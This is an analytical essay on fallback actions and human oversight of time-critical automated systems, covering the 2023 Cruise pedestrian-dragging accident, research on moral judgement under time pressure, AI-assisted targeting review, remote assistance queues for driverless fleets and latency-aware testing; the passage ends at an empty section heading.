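The danger of stopping in lane depends on how fast the other traffic is moving. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated an accident for the robotaxi company Cruise, cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night (Cruise, 2024). Including that delay, a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² behind a stationary car needs 30 to 40 m to stop from 10 m/s, and 150 to 180 m from 30 m/s. Braking in lane is therefore a reasonable fallback on a slow street but dangerous on a motorway.

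Cruise matched the manoeuvre to what the car could still do. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift, or completed its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. If a fault put its ability to drive at risk, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the main system entirely, it braked quickly in its lane. This order is sensible because a car should attempt less when its sensing is impaired, but it works only if the software correctly identifies what has failed.

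### Three tests for a fallback

A fallback starts when something has gone wrong and the system has no time to examine the situation closely. It is therefore more likely to work if someone can reverse it later, if it needs little information, and if it does not depend on the component that failed.

It is easy to overlook that the simple controller and the monitor need to be independent of the capable controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the monitor run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the capable controller, one crash can disable all three.

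For a car on a city street, braking in lane passes all three tests. The car can drive off again later, it needs almost no information to stop, and a separate brake controller can stop it even if the perception software has crashed. Driving on slowly fails the independence test whenever the perception software is at fault.

A drone that loses its radio link could hover, fly home or land. Hovering is easy to reverse, but it only postpones the decision until the battery runs low. Flying home requires the drone to know its position, so it is a poor choice if a jammer has blocked satellite navigation as well as the radio. Landing requires less navigation, but the drone could injure someone below. A designer might have the drone hover for 30 seconds in case the link returns, then fly home if navigation still works, and otherwise land at the nearest point clear of people.

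*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones. A simple, well-tested controller takes over from a complex one when a fault or an attack pushes the drone outside its safe limits. Errors in the complex controller don't affect the backup, but a faulty sensor might, because both controllers receive sensor data.

A moderation system that runs out of time can leave a post up, delete it, or hide it until a later review. Suppose a post would get 1,000 views an hour, has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful and has to wait three hours for review. Leaving it up leads to an average of 300 harmful views, which nobody can undo. Hiding it prevents these and delays an average of 2,700 harmless ones. Most readers lose little from the delay, but a warning about a fire or an invitation to a demonstration that evening may be useless three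 hours later.

Holding a post needs little information, and a simple timer can trigger the hold even if the classifier has crashed. But the hold needs a time limit and someone to review the post, or it becomes a deletion that nobody decided on. A group could also exploit holds by flooding the system with reports, which might slow it down so much that it starts holding posts by the group's opponents.

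A fallback such as braking in lane on a motorway can pass all three tests and still be a bad choice. Designers also have to compare how much harm each fallback would probably do, and to whom.

### The Cruise accident

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing Market Street in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds.

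| Time from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. This is the last moment at which a braking command could prevent contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
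| 5.8 s | The software detects a fault in the wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 6 m further on |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian either, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's timeline, which leaves about 2.1 s between the Nissan's impact and the last moment when a braking command would have been useful. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide with each other.

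After a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman, its software had to choose between staying still and pulling over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The software made two errors. Just before contact, the pedestrian's body was mostly hidden from the laser scanners, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the robotaxi and classified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software did not treat its position as a valid place to stop and drove on.

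The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because her body was obstructing its movement and the wheels were turning at different rates. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software did not recognise that a person was the cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m if it had not stopped when it did.

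The robotaxi had stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again, though it had no need to hurry. It had already started asking a remote operator for guidance. Waiting another ten seconds would have given it time for more checks, and perhaps a reply, at little extra risk from other traffic.

The pull-over failed all three tests. It required accurate information about where the pedestrian was, it relied on the tracking that had just lost her, and nobody could undo the injuries it might cause. Staying still would have left the option of pulling over a minute later.

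But staying still is not always right. A car stopped on a railway crossing should move, and this one finally stopped with a rear wheel on the pedestrian's legs. Cruise designed the pull-over to get cars out of traffic, where a stationary car can cause another crash. Any fallback therefore depends on a judgement about the situation, and that judgement can be wrong. A designer can limit the damage by favouring the more reversible option when that judgement is uncertain. For example, after hitting anything that might be a person, a car could stay where it is until a separate sensor or a human confirms that nobody is underneath.

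California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. As the remedy, Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise stated that the robotaxi would have remained stationary with this update, but did not explain how the update changed the classification of impacts or say whether the company had also corrected the map.

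Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent. Because a fallback rarely runs, an error in it can stay hidden for much longer than an error in ordinary driving.

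### What the new driving rules require

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official of the responsible working party who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after adoption. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement will accept cars approved in one another's territory. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual acceptance.

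Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor how the cars perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The cars must also record safety-relevant data, which investigators need to reconstruct an accident like Cruise's.

The rules also cover fallbacks. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security software vendor, distinguishes systems that rely on a person to take over from those that do not. If that person is absent or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, reports that a draft amendment in May replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table, and that the version adopted in June further changed the fallback requirements.

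"Mitigated" is the more accurate word, because a car that stops in a fast lane may have reduced the risk without minimising it. AUTOCRYPT describes the condition only as a safe and controlled state, a description that does not specify whether a car should stop in its lane or pull over. A manufacturer would have to justify that choice under the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

WAM reports that an automated car must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Cruise's pull-over would probably have failed this requirement, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

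## Giving the decision to a person

Cruise's robotaxi had started to request guidance from a remote operator before it drove off with a pedestrian underneath it. Many autonomous systems similarly rely on a person to take the wheel, approve a target or answer a question when the software has low confidence. This assumes that the person will make a better decision than the software. But the person has the same deadline, and the handover uses up part of the time. A remote operator has to receive the images and understand the scene, and someone in the driver's seat has to look up in time, which the operator in Tempe failed to do. Handing over a moral choice therefore makes sense only if people can make such choices well in the seconds that remain.

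### Fast refusals and slow sums

Much of the research on hurried moral judgement starts from the *dual-process account*, which Joshua Greene and colleagues put forward in 2001. According to this account, a fast emotional response makes people refuse to harm anyone, while slower, controlled reasoning adds up the lives saved and lost. This explains why most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but few would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although both actions trade one life for five. The thought of pushing someone provokes a strong emotional response that reasoning seldom overrides.

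Overriding the response should take time, so people in a hurry should refuse more often. Stenseke cites experiments in which an extra mental task slowed only utilitarian judgements, but these measured response time without limiting it. In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) limited response time. They gave 67 psychology students in Basel up to 35 s to read each of ten dilemmas. One group then had at most 8 s to say whether the proposed action was morally right, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. The table gives the average share of "no" answers.

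| Type of dilemma | At most 8 s | After 3 min |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to one person as the means of saving others | 52% | 31% |
| Physical harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% |
| Impersonal harm | 42% | 35% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. That row includes the case of throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. In a second experiment, 80 students had no time limit, but the researchers told half of them to answer quickly and half to take their time. For the same kind of dilemma, the shares were 50 per cent in the quick group and 32 per cent in the slower one.

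The 8 s limit can hardly have constrained the students in that group, who answered in under 3 s on average. Another group spent three minutes on a distracting task and then gave an intuitive answer. Their refusal rate was 31 per cent, the same as for students who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people can reason unconsciously while distracted. The delay may also have let the emotional response fade.

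### Why the effect now looks smaller

Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, pointed out that the Basel students could have made up their minds while reading. "Yes" was also always the utilitarian answer, so hurried students might just have been more inclined to say "no". In their first experiment, Cummins and Cummins scrolled the text past 189 students at a controlled pace and gave one group about 4.4 s to answer, plus 2 s after a warning. The hurried group again gave fewer utilitarian answers. The same happened in a second experiment when "no" was the utilitarian answer.

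Students with unlimited time took only 3.1 s on average to decide on the footbridge dilemma, and 85 per cent refused to push. These results did not fit the rest of the account, which implied that dilemmas involving force and intended harm would set emotion against reasoning and slow people down.

Later studies found smaller effects, or opposite ones. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, an experiment with about 1,100 people, those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who had to wait, a difference that chance could explain. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found that the share of utilitarian answers among 119 Japanese students fell from 52.9 per cent when they judged intuitively to 43.7 per cent when they deliberated, and to 37.0 per cent after a group discussion.

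Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies limited people's time; others burdened their memory, tired them out or told them how to think. On average, more opportunity to deliberate raised utilitarian judgement by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. If half of a hurried group gave the utilitarian answer, about 52 per cent of a group with time to think would do so. By comparison, the share of "yes" answers in the first row of the Basel table rose from 48 to 69 per cent. Rehren also found signs that small studies with contrary results had gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

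The average may hide real effects, because results varied widely between studies. The pooled effect was clearer among students and among Europeans, at 0.15 for each group, and Suter and Hertwig's participants were European students. The effect was 0.11 in studies that had checked that their manipulation worked.

The answers may also reveal little about how people reached them. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers classify anyone who chooses to save the larger group as a utilitarian reasoner, even though they might have guessed or made a mistake. A group that answered at random would look like an even split between utilitarians and their opponents. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* treats each dilemma as a conflict between two tendencies, without assuming separate fast and slow processes. People take longest when the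 two tendencies are about equally strong.

Haste therefore does not bias a supervisor's moral judgement in a reliable way that a designer could correct for. Even if haste did make people less utilitarian, their judgement would be worse only by a utilitarian standard.

### One second at the wheel

When people have only about a second to decide, they make mistakes that no moral theory justifies. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles emerged from fog in two lanes, though sometimes one lane was empty, and the driver chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles were objects, animals, people or groups. Each driver had 4 seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and 1 second in another.

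When one lane was empty, drivers hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of trials when they had 4 s and in 12.0 per cent when they had 1 s. If drivers who lost track picked a lane at random, they would be right half the time, so a 12 per cent error rate would mean that about 24 per cent of choices were random. However, the design implies only about 100 empty-lane trials at each speed, so the comparison is between roughly 12 errors and three.

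Choices in the remaining trials also became less consistent. A model that assigned one value to each obstacle predicted 92 per cent of choices when drivers had 4 s, but 81 per cent when they had 1 s. Slow reactions do not fully explain the errors, because drivers changed lanes more often with 1 s than with 4 s, and they made some errors by steering into the wrong lane rather than by failing to leave it.

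Sütfeld and colleagues see this as an argument for letting software decide in such emergencies. It is certainly an argument against handing the decision to a person with one second to make it. But software would need more than consistency, since a car that always hit the pedestrian would also be consistent.

*Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment that more closely resembles supervision. Sixty-one people watched videos of an automated vehicle and could intervene to change its lane. Five pedestrians appeared one, two or three seconds before the projected impact. Participants generally avoided the group but were more likely to steer into it when they had only one second.

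Time pressure seems to matter less when people have several seconds to decide. In *Think Fast*, Miles, at the University of Edinburgh, gave participants 7 s to choose between swerving and staying in lane, with pedestrians in the road and roadworks on the other side. Time pressure made them 1.23 times more likely to avoid the pedestrians and 1.32 times more likely to stay in their lane. If these figures are odds ratios, as is common in such analyses, the first would raise the share of participants avoiding the pedestrians from, for example, 60 per cent to about 65. A passenger in the car had a much larger effect, making participants almost five times more likely to hit the pedestrians.

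### What an invented dilemma leaves out

Researchers can change the time limit in an invented dilemma and keep everything else the same, so these experiments are a fair test of whether time changes people's answers. But they are a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency, because nobody dies if the participant chooses badly and the text usually states exactly what each action will cause.

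How researchers present a dilemma can affect people's choices far more than the time limit does. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10 per cent of people who read the footbridge dilemma endorsed pushing the stranger, but up to 70 per cent of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed.

Most dilemmas also offer only two options. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, criticises this because real choices are rarely so stark. A driver can often brake and steer a little at the same time, and a commander can ask for another look at a building. Forcing a choice between two options removes the compromises that an experienced person might find, which are perhaps the main reason for involving one.

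In many experiments, the time limit also starts only after participants have read the scenario. The Basel students had 35 s to read before their 8 s began, whereas a remote operator with 8 s has to both work out what is happening and decide what to do. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* used an 8 s limit that included reading, which is closer to the operator's position but makes it hard to tell a hasty judgement from a misread scene.

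### Drone operators with an AI adviser

The person often receives a recommendation along with the problem. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In each trial, they read about enemy forces and the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. In some trials, an attack was clearly justified or clearly unjustified. In the moral trials, an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

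Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 seconds in others. They worked with and without an AI. When present, the AI gave its recommendation after they had reviewed the details. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

They attacked in 95.8 per cent of the trials that justified it, 1.8 per cent of those that ruled it out and 60.3 per cent of the moral trials. The paper reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on these shares. It does report small changes in felt responsibility:

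| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI / with AI | 75.2 / 69.1 |
| 15 s / 4 s, all trials | 73.3 / 70.8 |
| 15 s / 4 s, moral trials | 73.8 / 70.3 |

Salatino and colleagues predicted that hurried participants would rely more on the AI, but the paper contains no measure of reliance, such as how often people followed a wrong recommendation. They treat the lower responsibility ratings at 4 s as support for the prediction, which does not follow, since people may feel less responsible simply because they had little time to think. The published statistics also imply that about 28 of the 36 participants were included in the analysis of attacks and 34 in the analysis of responsibility, and the paper does not explain the difference.

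*Split-Second Decisions*, a later preprint with a similar task, did test reliance by making some of the recommendations obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not increase this effect, and on its own it did not significantly change their moral choices. Participants again felt less responsible with AI assistance, especially under high time pressure, though they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong.

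Experiments without a moral choice have given less reassuring results. Salatino and colleagues cite work by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions using automated advice. Participants detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Time may not have mattered in the drone experiment because the errors were obvious, while subtle errors take longer to find.

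The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* also shows how hard it is to say what the right choice would have been. Five officers classed 55 of 128 invented situations as morally demanding. Five others said in which of these they would attack, and the researchers kept 15 situations where at least one would. The officers chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 selected situations, exactly one officer in five favoured attacking in each, so the officers disagreed about every case and their answers are not a perfect standard. If the Brussels experiment used the same situations, its participants attacked three times as often as the officers. Haste is not an obvious explanation for this difference, since the paper reports no effect of the time limit.

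How responsible people feel is also hard to interpret. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes an indirect measure of the sense of control. People judge the interval between an action and its result to be shorter if they acted intentionally. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, but the indirect measure rose in morally difficult situations. A lower rating of responsibility is therefore weak evidence that people had stopped engaging with the decision.

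One possible safeguard is to make people record their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants first classified ambiguous pictures as enemies or civilians, then received an AI agent's opinion and could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The opinions were random, which participants did not know, and they reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent. The pictures were not meant to resemble real military images, so this figure is weak evidence of how trained analysts would perform. But the result suggests that a first judgement gives little protection if the person has no further evidence to support it.

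### Approving a list of targets

These questions matter most in military targeting. The stated benefit of AI there is that it reduces hours of data analysis to seconds. The person who approves an attack gains time only if the armed forces use some of the saved hours for that decision.

Suppose documenting a target used to take two hours and now takes ten seconds. A commander could add a 30-minute check and still finish in about a quarter of the original time. But the software could produce 200 proposals a day. Five reviewers working six hours each would then have nine minutes per proposal, and with 1,000 proposals a day they would have less than two minutes.

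*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* examines a harder case, a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones during combat. A drone might quickly supply a list of targets that includes a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat, and the pilot might miss the error in the rush. According to the paper, operators of some weapon systems already feel outpaced, and fast, confusing situations can strengthen *automation bias*, the tendency to overrate a machine's output and disregard evidence against it.

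A record of approvals does not show that anyone deliberated. Suppose that five of 100 proposals are wrong. One reviewer spends ten minutes on each, catches four of the errors, and approves the other 96. Another glances at each for 20 seconds and approves all 100. Their approval rates are almost the same, although the first worked for nearly 17 hours and the second for 33 minutes.

More time also does little to help a reviewer who has only the information the software had. In the earlier example of a weapon with an ethical governor, a reviewer shown only the label "combatant" would approve the same 190 attacks, half of them on civilians.

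A school in Minab, Iran, was struck in 2026, but it has not been established whether AI contributed to the attack. An investigator would have to determine whether software proposed the site, ranked it above others, summarised an old file or played no role. Evidence that the armed forces used AI elsewhere in the same campaign would not settle this.

To prevent another such strike, investigators need to know whether the reviewer lacked accurate information or the time to examine it. If a database wrongly listed a school as a military building, a reviewer who consulted only that database could approve an attack even after an hour's thought, while a recent photograph might prevent it in a minute. If the reviewer had the photograph but no time to open it, a longer review would help. The reviewer's signature would show only who gave approval, so an investigator would also need the age of each record,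 the software's output, and a log of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

These difficulties suggest several changes to the review. The screen could show the date and source of each piece of evidence, and the reviewer could have access to at least one source that the software did not use. The reviewer also needs to be able to ask for another look, as well as approve or reject. That option will help little if commanders treat every request for more information as a failure to keep up.

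### A hundred cars and a few helpers

Companies that run driverless cars employ people who respond remotely to the cars' requests for help, for example with passing a blocked lane. If a response takes 30 s, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 450 m before receiving it, so remote help suits a car that can stop and wait but is too slow for one about to hit someone.

Suppose that a fleet has 100 cars, each of which asks for help once an hour, and that an answer takes 30 s on average. The requests add up to 3,000 s of work per hour, which occupies 0.83 of a helper. One helper might seem enough, but requests arrive unevenly, and a car that asks while the helper is busy has to wait. A standard queueing model, with requests at random times and answers of varying length, gives these averages:

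| Helpers | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 s |
| 2 | 6 s |
| 3 | 1 s |

With three helpers, the service works almost instantly on an ordinary day. Suppose something makes every car ask for help 20 times an hour. If all 100 cars were moving, they would send 33 requests a minute, enough to occupy 16.7 helpers, but the three on duty can answer only six a minute. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, each car drives for three minutes and waits almost 14 for its next answer, so about 82 of the 100 cars are standing still at any moment.

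Three helpers are plenty only if the cars run into trouble independently. A power cut, a flood or a faulty map can make all the cars need help at the same time.

When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Reports said they were waiting for confirmation from staff, which Waymo partly confirmed a few days later. The company said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. A surge of requests during the power cut created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion.

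Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the power cut did not immobilise the whole fleet. But that figure does not measure delay, because it may include crossings by cars that first waited ten minutes. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment. It announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

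Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction, but if dozens of cars do it at the same time, they can block an ambulance. A designer who considers only a single car will miss that harm, as will a helper who sees only one junction.

### Giving people time they can use

A system can often ask for help earlier. If a car travelling at 10 m/s learns from another car that the traffic lights are out 1 km ahead, a helper has 100 s to answer before the car reaches them. The car could also take another route. But earlier warnings are less certain, and many of the problems will be gone by the time the car arrives. If only one early request in five is necessary, the ordinary workload in the example rises from 0.83 to about 4.2 helpers.

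People can also decide on a policy instead of on each case. A helper who spent 30 s on each of 7,000 dark junctions would need 58 hours. A duty manager and the city's traffic department could instead spend one hour agreeing when cars may cross without asking, and at what speed. They would have time to consider ambulances, pedestrians and the effect of many stationary cars, none of which a helper can weigh properly in 30 s. A mistake in the policy would affect every junction, so the policy should expire after a few hours unless someone renews it, and the managers should watch the first crossings closely.

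Having a person review individual decisions is most useful where waiting does little harm. A moderation system can hide a doubtful post for an hour while a person reads it, and a delivery van can stay parked until someone answers. For choices that cannot wait, designers have to rely on rules and fallback actions that people set in advance. People can then review the results and correct the rules.

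In the targeting example, suppose that 50 of the day's 200 proposals are urgent and that the other 150 concern buildings that will still be there next week. The five reviewers have 1,800 minutes between them. If they spend 20 minutes on each urgent proposal, they have 800 minutes left, enough to examine 26 buildings for half an hour each while the other 124 wait.

Commanders might respond by calling more buildings urgent, so someone who did not propose the target should decide whether it can wait. If the software kept producing 150 such proposals a day, the backlog would grow by 124 every day. Commanders would then have to add reviewers, propose fewer attacks or openly accept that nobody had examined most of the buildings properly.

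## Testing whether the balance is right

Before a system goes into use, its designers choose a time limit for deliberation, a threshold for the evidence and a fallback action. Even when each choice looks sensible by itself, the combination can fail, as it did in Tempe. An assessor therefore has to test the whole system and check how long its answers take as well as whether they are right, because a right answer may arrive too late.

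### Measuring the slowest responses

Suppose a van must make each decision within 250 ms. Of 1,000 decisions, 980 take 100 ms and 20 take 600 ms. The average is only 110 ms, yet the van misses the deadline 20 times. At ten decisions a second, it would miss 720 deadlines an hour.

Engineers describe such extremes with percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 per cent of responses arrive. In this example the 95th percentile is 100 ms and the 99th is 600 ms. Delays at the slow end are usually called *tail latency*. A percentile can also hide late responses. If only five of the 1,000 decisions were slow, the 99th percentile would be 100 ms, but the van would still miss 180 deadlines an hour. An assessor should therefore also report the share of missed deadlines and the slowest response. Even if none of 1,000 decisions is late, the true rate of late decisions could be as high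 as 0.3 per cent, or 108 an hour.

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, measured Baidu's Apollo software and found an average latency of 74 ms and a worst case of 203 ms. To find out how fast the software had to be, they added increasingly long delays to the car's commands until it crashed. At 25 km/h, with the hazard hidden until it was 3.9 m away, the car had to respond within about 160 ms. The average latency was within this limit, but the worst case exceeded it. Latency also rose with traffic density, so tests on quiet roads would underestimate the slowest response times.

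Response time should be measured from when the event happens. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual measure leaves out the wait for the next sensor reading, which can be 33 ms for a camera that takes 30 images a second and 100 ms for a laser scanner that takes ten readings a second.

*Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) argues that keeping latency predictable and within the limit matters more than making the tail as short as possible. If the slowest responses arrive well before the deadline, the system could probably use some of the spare time to make better decisions.

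### Scoring answers against the present

Researchers usually test an object detector by comparing its output with the image it analysed, however long the analysis took. On a road, that image is out of date by the time the output is ready. If a detector takes 700 ms to analyse an image, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 10.5 m in that time.

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a measure called *streaming accuracy*, which takes this delay into account. The test plays recorded street video at its normal speed of 30 images a second. At every new image, it compares the detector's latest output with where the objects are now, even if that output describes an earlier image. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, locates them accurately and raises few false alarms.

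| Detector and method | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, ignoring delay | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium, sometimes waiting for a fresh image | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector lost more than four fifths of its score once delay was counted. The fast one kept up with the video but missed too much, and a detector of medium speed did better than either. It improved further when the software sometimes waited a few milliseconds for a fresh image instead of starting at once on one that was about to go out of date. Forecasting, which moves each object along its path to where it should be by now, helped most. Because it compensated for some of the delay, a slower and more accurate setting became the best one.

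These times depend on the graphics processor, but faster hardware would not remove the problem. Even in a simulation with unlimited processors, the best score was only 20.3.

Later researchers refined the measure and applied it elsewhere. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the best setting depends on the surroundings, so a setting chosen for its average score can be wrong for a particular street. *FOVEA* (2021) raised streaming accuracy by magnifying the important parts of each image. Detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images alone have a harder task. *Are We Ready for Vision Centric Driving Streaming Perception* (2023) reports that they typically process about three images a second. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests such detectors with randomly varying delays.

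An assessor can score moral choices in the same way. If the van decides to swerve towards an empty kerb, the score depends on whether the kerb is still empty when the van gets there.

Recorded video cannot show how the street would respond to the van. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, instead let their software drive a simulated car and added delays. The car collided in at most a quarter of runs with delays of up to 100 ms, but in 83 to 100 per cent of runs with a delay of 200 ms. Each setting had only 12 runs, and the researchers also made the software issue commands less often at delays of 100 ms or more, so delay alone may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is large, and an assessor who had tested only 50 and 100 ms would not have expected it.

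### Replaying cases with more time

An assessor can measure how much limited computing time worsens a planner's choices by replaying recorded cases and letting the planner run for much longer, say ten seconds each. The planner should receive only the measurements it had at the original moment. If it also receives later images, the test can't separate the effect of more computing time from the effect of more evidence.

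The table shows a test of 1,000 cases at three time limits, with figures invented for illustration. A choice counts as changed if it differs from the one the system makes after ten seconds. The harm from hasty choices is the net harm that the ten-second choices would have avoided, so cases where the ten-second choice was worse reduce the total. Cases that missed the deadline count only as missed deadlines, at 2 units of harm each.

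| Time limit | Missed deadlines | Changed choices | Harm from hasty choices | Harm from missed deadlines | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 2 | 120 | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| 150 ms | 12 | 40 | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 400 ms | 60 | 15 | 6 | 120 | 126 |

Of the three limits, 150 ms is best because it has the lowest total harm. Raising the limit from 50 to 150 ms removes 68 units of harm from hasty choices and adds 20 from missed deadlines. Raising it further to 400 ms removes only 16 more units from hasty choices and adds 96 from missed deadlines. The true optimum may be 100 or 200 ms, so the assessor should next test limits on either side of 150 ms.

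Choosing the time limit by either count alone would cause at least twice as much harm as choosing 150 ms. The 50 ms limit has the fewest missed deadlines, and the 400 ms limit has the fewest changed choices.

The result also depends on the harm assigned to a missed deadline. The 150 ms limit stays the best of the three as long as that harm is between about 0.33 and 6.8 units. If engineers improved the fallback until a missed deadline did only 0.3 units of harm, the 400 ms limit would become slightly better. A designer who changes the fallback should therefore repeat the test.

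An assessor should also replay every case at its original limit, because some programs give different answers on different runs, as the language models in Madur's study did. If 30 choices change without any extra time, most of the 40 changes at 150 ms may not be due to haste. The number of missed deadlines also varies by chance. With 12 missed in this sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 per 1,000 cases.

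### Overloading the system on purpose

Recorded cases come mostly from ordinary days, so an assessor has to create the difficult cases. Suppose the van's planner needs 40 ms plus 5 ms for each object nearby. It takes 100 ms when there are 12 objects, but 265 ms when there are 45 outside a school at closing time.

A longer surge of data can do more damage. Suppose images arrive every 100 ms, and the software takes 110 ms to process each one and never skips any. The hundredth result is then 1.1 s old when it is ready. A one-second test would show only a slight delay, so test surges should last at least as long as surges might on the road.

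To test how the van handles a lost sensor, the assessor can cut off a camera at various moments, including just after it has detected a child. The van should not treat the missing images as an empty street, and it should start the fallback early enough for the fallback to work. The assessor can also test conflicting inputs, such as an object that the laser scanner detects but the camera does not. Timing errors can cause conflicts too. If one sensor lags by 200 ms, a cyclist riding at 6 m/s appears in two places 1.2 m apart, and the software may treat them as two cyclists. The assessor should combine some of these faults, because a storm can blind a camera and fill the road with slow traffic at the same time.

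Simulation allows many such tests, but testers need to check what it leaves out. *TeraSim* (2025) found that, over about 6,000 simulated runs, the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving program, crashed roughly 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so even this demanding test did not cover lost sensors or conflicting inputs.

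### Who bears the errors

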